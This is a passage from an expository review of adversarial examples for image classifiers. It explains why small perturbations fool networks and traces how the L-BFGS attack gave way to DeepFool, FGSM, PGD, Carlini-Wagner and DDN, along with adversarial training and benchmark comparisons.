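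The analogy cannot literally apply to these networks, because their Lipschitz bounds are finite. A network with a finite bound is continuous, so when one label has a clear lead on an image, every image within some small distance gets the same label. Errors therefore cannot be arbitrarily close to a correctly labelled image, and each adversarial image is surrounded by a small ball of other adversarial images. The size of these regions is still an open question.

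Gu and Rigazio expected the "blind-spots" of neural networks to be small, and hoped that added noise would make the networks classify adversarial images correctly again. For their convolutional network, noise at the input and in the hidden layers recovered only a little over 35% of the images, so they concluded that the blind-spots were fairly large.

Tabacof and Valle tested this more systematically in 2015. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: logistic regression on MNIST, a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, an ImageNet network. They added Gaussian noise to each adversarial image and its original 100 times at each noise level, with a variance from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial perturbation. Moving all the adversarial images out of the adversarial region took noise well above the size of the perturbation, especially for OverFeat. The originals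 were much more stable still.

This is good evidence against tiny pockets, but it does not show that the regions are deep. Random noise is almost parallel to a flat boundary, so an image that the attack has moved just past one can keep its wrong label under strong noise even though it is close to the correct region.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. Bell and colleagues measured the noise level at which 30% of the noisy copies of an image change label. For a 200-200-10 network, this level averaged 0.56 for adversarial images and 0.73 for natural ones. For their largest convolutional network, the averages were 0.093 and 0.79, so noise slightly smaller than the perturbation changed the labels of many adversarial images. For the linear classifier with the strongest weight decay, adversarial images were more stable than natural ones, probably because the attack had to change the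 images so much.

A nearly flat boundary also explains the original comparison with noise. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved the √n gap between random noise and the smallest adversarial perturbation for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to slightly curved boundaries. For an MNIST image 1.6 from a flat boundary, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have to deviate by 16 standard deviations to cross it. A flat boundary can therefore explain, without pockets, why the sigmoid networks made no errors at that noise level.

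Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested the flat-boundary picture on larger images in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, a flat boundary must lie at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the image, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is only 0.23 away, whereas the noise has a length of about 5.5 on a 32 × 32 colour image. For several networks, most images had adversarial examples at roughly the distance the formula predicts.

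At Shalizi's reading group in 2014, David Choi suggested that the phenomenon might be generic in very high dimensions, because most of a region's volume lies close to its surface. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proved a version of this for data on a high-dimensional sphere. For any model with even a small error rate, the average distance to the nearest error must be small. But *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that such proofs do not readily extend to targeted attacks like this one, since the target class may fill only a tiny part of the space. A proof that some error is nearby therefore does not explain why such a small change can make a network label an arbitrary photograph "ostrich", one of a thousand classes.

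Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, proposed almost the opposite of the rare-pockets explanation. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network was more than 90% confident of a chosen class. For 32 × 32 colour images, the resulting inputs varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real images of a class varied along about ten. If each class's region spreads through nearly the whole space, every image is close to every class's region. The count may partly reflect the random starting points, which already vary in every dimension. A comparison of 18 networks provides stronger evidence, since networks whose class regions had fewer dimensions tended to resist attacks better.

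## Why did faster and stronger attacks replace it?

The L-BFGS attack is slow because it computes many gradients for each value of c and must search for c again for every image and target label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed it against their own attack, DeepFool, and against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. They used a 2015 laptop without GPU acceleration and attacked two networks for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives the time per image and the average L2 norm of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's L2 norm.

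| Network | L-BFGS | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | over 2 s; 0.12 | 50 ms; 0.11 | 10 ms; 0.39 |
| MNIST, LeNet | over 4 s; 0.25 | 110 ms; 0.20 | 20 ms; 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | over 7 s; 0.039 | 220 ms; 0.030 | 50 ms; 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | over 50 s; 0.024 | 1,100 ms; 0.023 | 180 ms; 0.12 |

DeepFool was at least 30 times faster than L-BFGS on every network, and its perturbations were 4% to 23% smaller. FGSM was faster still, but its perturbations were three to five times as large as those of L-BFGS. Part of that gap arose because FGSM limits the L-infinity norm, not the L2 norm, and because the comparison used the same step size for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

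"DeepFool: A Simple and Accurate Method to Fool Deep Neural Networks" omits L-BFGS results for ImageNet on the grounds that the method is too slow for large datasets. At 50 seconds per image, attacking the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set would take about four weeks.

DeepFool is fast because it treats the network as linear at each step. If a score f separated two classes and were linear with gradient w, the shortest perturbation from an input x to the boundary would be r = −f(x)w/‖w‖². With more classes, DeepFool uses this formula to estimate the distance to each boundary, steps to the nearest one, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. It usually needs fewer than three steps, and then lengthens the perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. With two classes, this procedure is Newton's method for finding a zero of f, so DeepFool needs only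 first derivatives and not the curvature that L-BFGS estimates.

DeepFool also solves an easier problem. It is untargeted, so it can move toward the nearest boundary, and the published algorithm has no box constraint. On the two-pixel image used earlier, it would take the shortest path to the boundary, even though that path leaves the box. Some of DeepFool's small lead in accuracy may come from these differences.

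### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM in 2014 from a new explanation of adversarial examples. Where the original paper had suggested rare pockets, they argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. A perturbation r changes a linear score w · x by w · r. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the score rises most when every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

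r = ε sign(w)

Changing each pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises a linear model's score by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. The L-infinity norm of the change stays at ε however many pixels there are, but the effect on the score grows with n. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. If m is 0.01, changing each value by one brightness level, 1/255, raises the score by 5.9.

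For a network, the attacker replaces the score with the loss J for the correct label y, and the weights with the gradient of that loss:

r = ε sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

A single backward pass gives the whole perturbation, so the attacker doesn't need to search for c or run an optimizer. This version is untargeted. To target a particular label, the attacker instead steps against the gradient of the loss for that label.

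For logistic regression, the formula gives the worst perturbation of its size. A model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of the digits wrong at ε = 0.25. On all ten MNIST digits, the same ε produced error rates of 99.9% for a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1.

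Goodfellow and colleagues took FGSM's success as evidence for the linear explanation. It is good evidence, but it comes from larger perturbations than L-BFGS needed. An ε of 0.25 gives an RMS distortion of 0.25, about two to four times the distortions with which the L-BFGS attack had fooled six MNIST models every time. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the size by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the altered digits.

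FGSM's larger effect was on adversarial training, for which L-BFGS had been too slow. At the laptop speeds measured in 2015, making one L-BFGS example for each of MNIST's 60,000 training images would take more than 33 hours for the fully connected network, compared with ten minutes for FGSM. And training needs new examples on every pass through the data, because the network keeps changing. Goodfellow and colleagues could therefore add the attack directly to the training loss:

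½ J(x, y) + ½ J(x + ε sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)), y)

Training with FGSM examples reduced a maxout network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%. Training on random noise of the same size, with each pixel shifted up or down by ε, hardly helped. The error on FGSM examples was still 86.2%, because random changes mostly cancel out in the score.

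The 17.9% figure measures resistance only to the attack used in training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their four networks for five more passes on FGSM examples and found that this could make them easier to fool with DeepFool. The extra training also raised the MNIST LeNet's error on ordinary digits from 1% to 4.4%. Five passes on DeepFool's smaller perturbations made the MNIST networks about 50% more robust by the same measure. The researchers suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large. Their test favours DeepFool, which supplied both the training examples and the measurement, but it was an early sign that a fast attack could mislead researchers about how well a defence worked.

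### From the smallest perturbation to a fixed budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found a more serious problem. Networks that they trained on FGSM examples with a large ε learned to handle that narrow set of images and had no resistance to an attack that took several steps. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a small version of the FGSM step:

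xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here L is the loss, θ is the network's weights, α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted image. Under the L-infinity norm, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. The same clipping enforces the box constraint, for which Szegedy's team had needed a special optimizer.

Mądry and colleagues put the attack inside the definition of what training should achieve:

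min over θ of the average, over training images, of max over permitted r of L(θ, x + r, y)

For each batch, the trainer approximates the inner maximum by running the PGD attack on the images. The trainer then works on the outer minimum by updating the weights on the altered images, as in ordinary training.

A deep network's loss has many local maxima, so PGD might have missed much worse perturbations. To check, the team restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find maxima with much higher loss. The conjecture covers L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from gradients alone. The restarts do not rule out isolated, higher maxima that gradient methods rarely reach.

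The MNIST network trained with PGD classified 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack tested, which used an ε of 0.3, 100 steps and 20 restarts. For CIFAR-10, with an ε of 8/255, accuracy was 87.3% on ordinary images and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have given 56.1%, overstating accuracy under attack by about ten points. Training took a lot of computation, with seven PGD steps per batch for CIFAR-10 and 40 for MNIST, but the number of steps was the same for every image and, unlike the L-BFGS attack, PGD didn't require a search for c.

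Like Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack, PGD works within a fixed perturbation budget, while L-BFGS looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake. In 2019, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues explained in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* why the fixed-budget problem is easier. Its limits apply to the perturbation itself, so an attack can enforce them by projection. A minimum-norm attack has to satisfy a condition on the network's label, which no simple projection can enforce.

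A fixed budget suits adversarial training, because the inner problem is to find the highest loss within the permitted region. A minimum-norm example lies just past the decision boundary, where the loss is still moderate (about 0.69 when two labels are tied and the others are negligible). A fixed budget also suits a test of whether a defence withstands perturbations up to a particular ε. A minimum-norm attack finds a separate distance for each image, so one run gives the network's accuracy at every ε.

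### A better loss for the original problem

Carlini and Wagner kept the minimum-norm question in 2016 but changed almost everything else about the search. Their L2 attack looks for the vector w that minimises:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₗ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₗ(x′), −κ)

Z stands for the logits and l for the target label. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel of x′ lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is, so the optimizer needs no box constraint. The attack uses Adam, an optimizer common in network training that adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent found equally good solutions but took longer. A binary search sets c, which multiplies the loss in this attack.

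With κ = 0, f stops falling once the target has the highest logit, but with a larger κ it keeps falling until the target leads by κ. Minimal perturbations transfer poorly to other networks, and a larger κ helps with this. Between two MNIST networks trained on different halves of the data, the transfer rate rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at around κ = 20.

The choice of loss mattered more than how the attack enforced the box constraint. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on 1,000 MNIST cases with random target labels, using Adam for all of them. The average L2 distance was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47, or 20% lower, with the difference of logits. Replacing tanh with simple projection reduced the second distance only slightly, to 3.41. The comparison was thorough but slow, with 20 values of c and 10,000 Adam steps for each, or 200,000 steps per case.

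They explained the gap by the size of the gradient. They measured an average cross-entropy gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to get the search moving is far too large later, so the search overshoots. This explanation makes sense for an untargeted attack, where the loss for the correct label and its gradient both start close to zero. It is less convincing for a targeted attack. The derivative of the target's cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, where p is the target's probability, so it is close to −1 when p is tiny. Part of the gap may instead arise because cross-entropy rewards changes to logits that are already low enough, which lengthened the perturbation in the earlier three-class example.

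Carlini and Wagner mainly wanted to test defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a "temperature", such as 100, before the softmax. The defender then uses this network's output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, but runs it at a temperature of 1 after training. Because training divided the second network's logits by 100, it has learned to make them roughly 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

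When the logits are very large, the softmax gives the top label a probability of almost exactly 1, and the other probabilities are often so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient then rounds to zero too, so L-BFGS has no direction to follow and stops where it started. Biggio's team had seen gradient descent stall on very confident malware detectors for much the same reason.

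When Carlini and Wagner gave L-BFGS their logit loss, it no longer failed on distilled networks. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax also fixed it. The failure therefore came from how the software computed the objective, not from the optimizer. The exact derivative of the target's cross-entropy is close to −1, so code that calculates this loss directly from the logits should not stall. FGSM still failed after the same division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

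Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every distilled network and image they tried. Distillation increased the average L2 size of the perturbations from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

The new attacks were stronger but typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks, though none took more than a few minutes per image. The results tables don't include L-BFGS, so the evidence that the new attacks improved on its distances is indirect. In untargeted tests, the new L2 attack had an average distance of 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet, compared with 0.85 and 0.91 for DeepFool. In 2015, DeepFool had achieved slightly smaller distances than L-BFGS on different networks.

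The search over c remained the bottleneck. Rony and colleagues found that the best value of c for the Carlini–Wagner attack ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images, so no single value suits every image. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), doesn't use c. It takes a step along the gradient, then rescales the perturbation to a set length. DDN shortens that length by 5% if the current image already fools the network and lengthens it by 5% otherwise. In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN took less than 10 minutes and found smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which took more than 35 hours.

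None of these attacks reliably finds the true minimum. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) divided ReLU networks into their linear regions and solved the problem exactly within several hundred regions per image. Their results showed that PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner sometimes greatly overestimated L2 robustness, especially for networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks.

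### How the two kinds of attack compare now

By the 2020s, the main difficulty was comparing dozens of attacks fairly. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) limited each of 102 implementations to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The benchmark scores each attack by how close its perturbations come in size to the smallest that any tested attack found, with 100% as a perfect score (*Evaluating the Evaluators*, 2025).

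Under the L2 norm on CIFAR-10, DDN tied at 92.9% with APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, so Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest ε at which it succeeded. Under the L-infinity norm, two versions of APGD led with 97.6% and 97.5%. FGSM scored 62.9%, and two DeepFool implementations scored only 41% and 32% under L2. The Carlini–Wagner L-infinity attack scored 62.5%, but the limit of 2,000 passes is far below its usual 10,000 steps for each c. Nearly all the leading attacks used only the gradient's direction, and the best ones shrank their steps over time. The researchers did not identify curvature, which L-BFGS estimates, as an ingredient of the strongest attacks.

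An attack's implementation could matter as much as its algorithm. Under the L1 norm, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in another library, which used up the available passes on restarts.

The newest comparison, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), compares teams of minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack, a standard fixed-budget test that combines four attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues chose the teams using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with up to 12,000 passes per image. Across the whole range of ε, the teams matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks under L2, all 13 under L1 and 10 under L-infinity. The scoring favours the teams, because it measures every attack against the best results from the pool of attacks from which the teams were chosen.

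A comparison at AutoAttack's own ε avoids this bias. At that ε, the teams matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks under L2, even with only 4,000 passes. Under L-infinity they did so on just 5, and AutoAttack led by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Fixed-budget attacks therefore keep a very small advantage on the problem they were built for, while minimum-norm attacks are now stronger under L2, the norm used by the original L-BFGS attack. The choice of ε also affects which defence looks best. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking as ε varied.

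The two families have become less distinct, since Scionis and colleagues adapted APGD into a minimum-norm attack and used it in their teams of attacks. Their pool of seven attacks includes DDN but not L-BFGS or Carlini–Wagner.

PGD has lost some of its speed advantage. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a strong PGD test may need thousands of steps, as many as a full L-BFGS search over c can take, and proposes a way to stop early without weakening the attack. Second-order methods have also returned, but to reduce the computation needed for training rather than to find the smallest perturbation. *SORA* (2026) uses one in fast adversarial training, where it takes a single step from a random start and keeps a running estimate of how linear the loss is.

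Both large benchmarks count any wrong label as a success, so they do not show which current attack is best at finding the smallest change that produces one particular label, the task Szegedy's team set.
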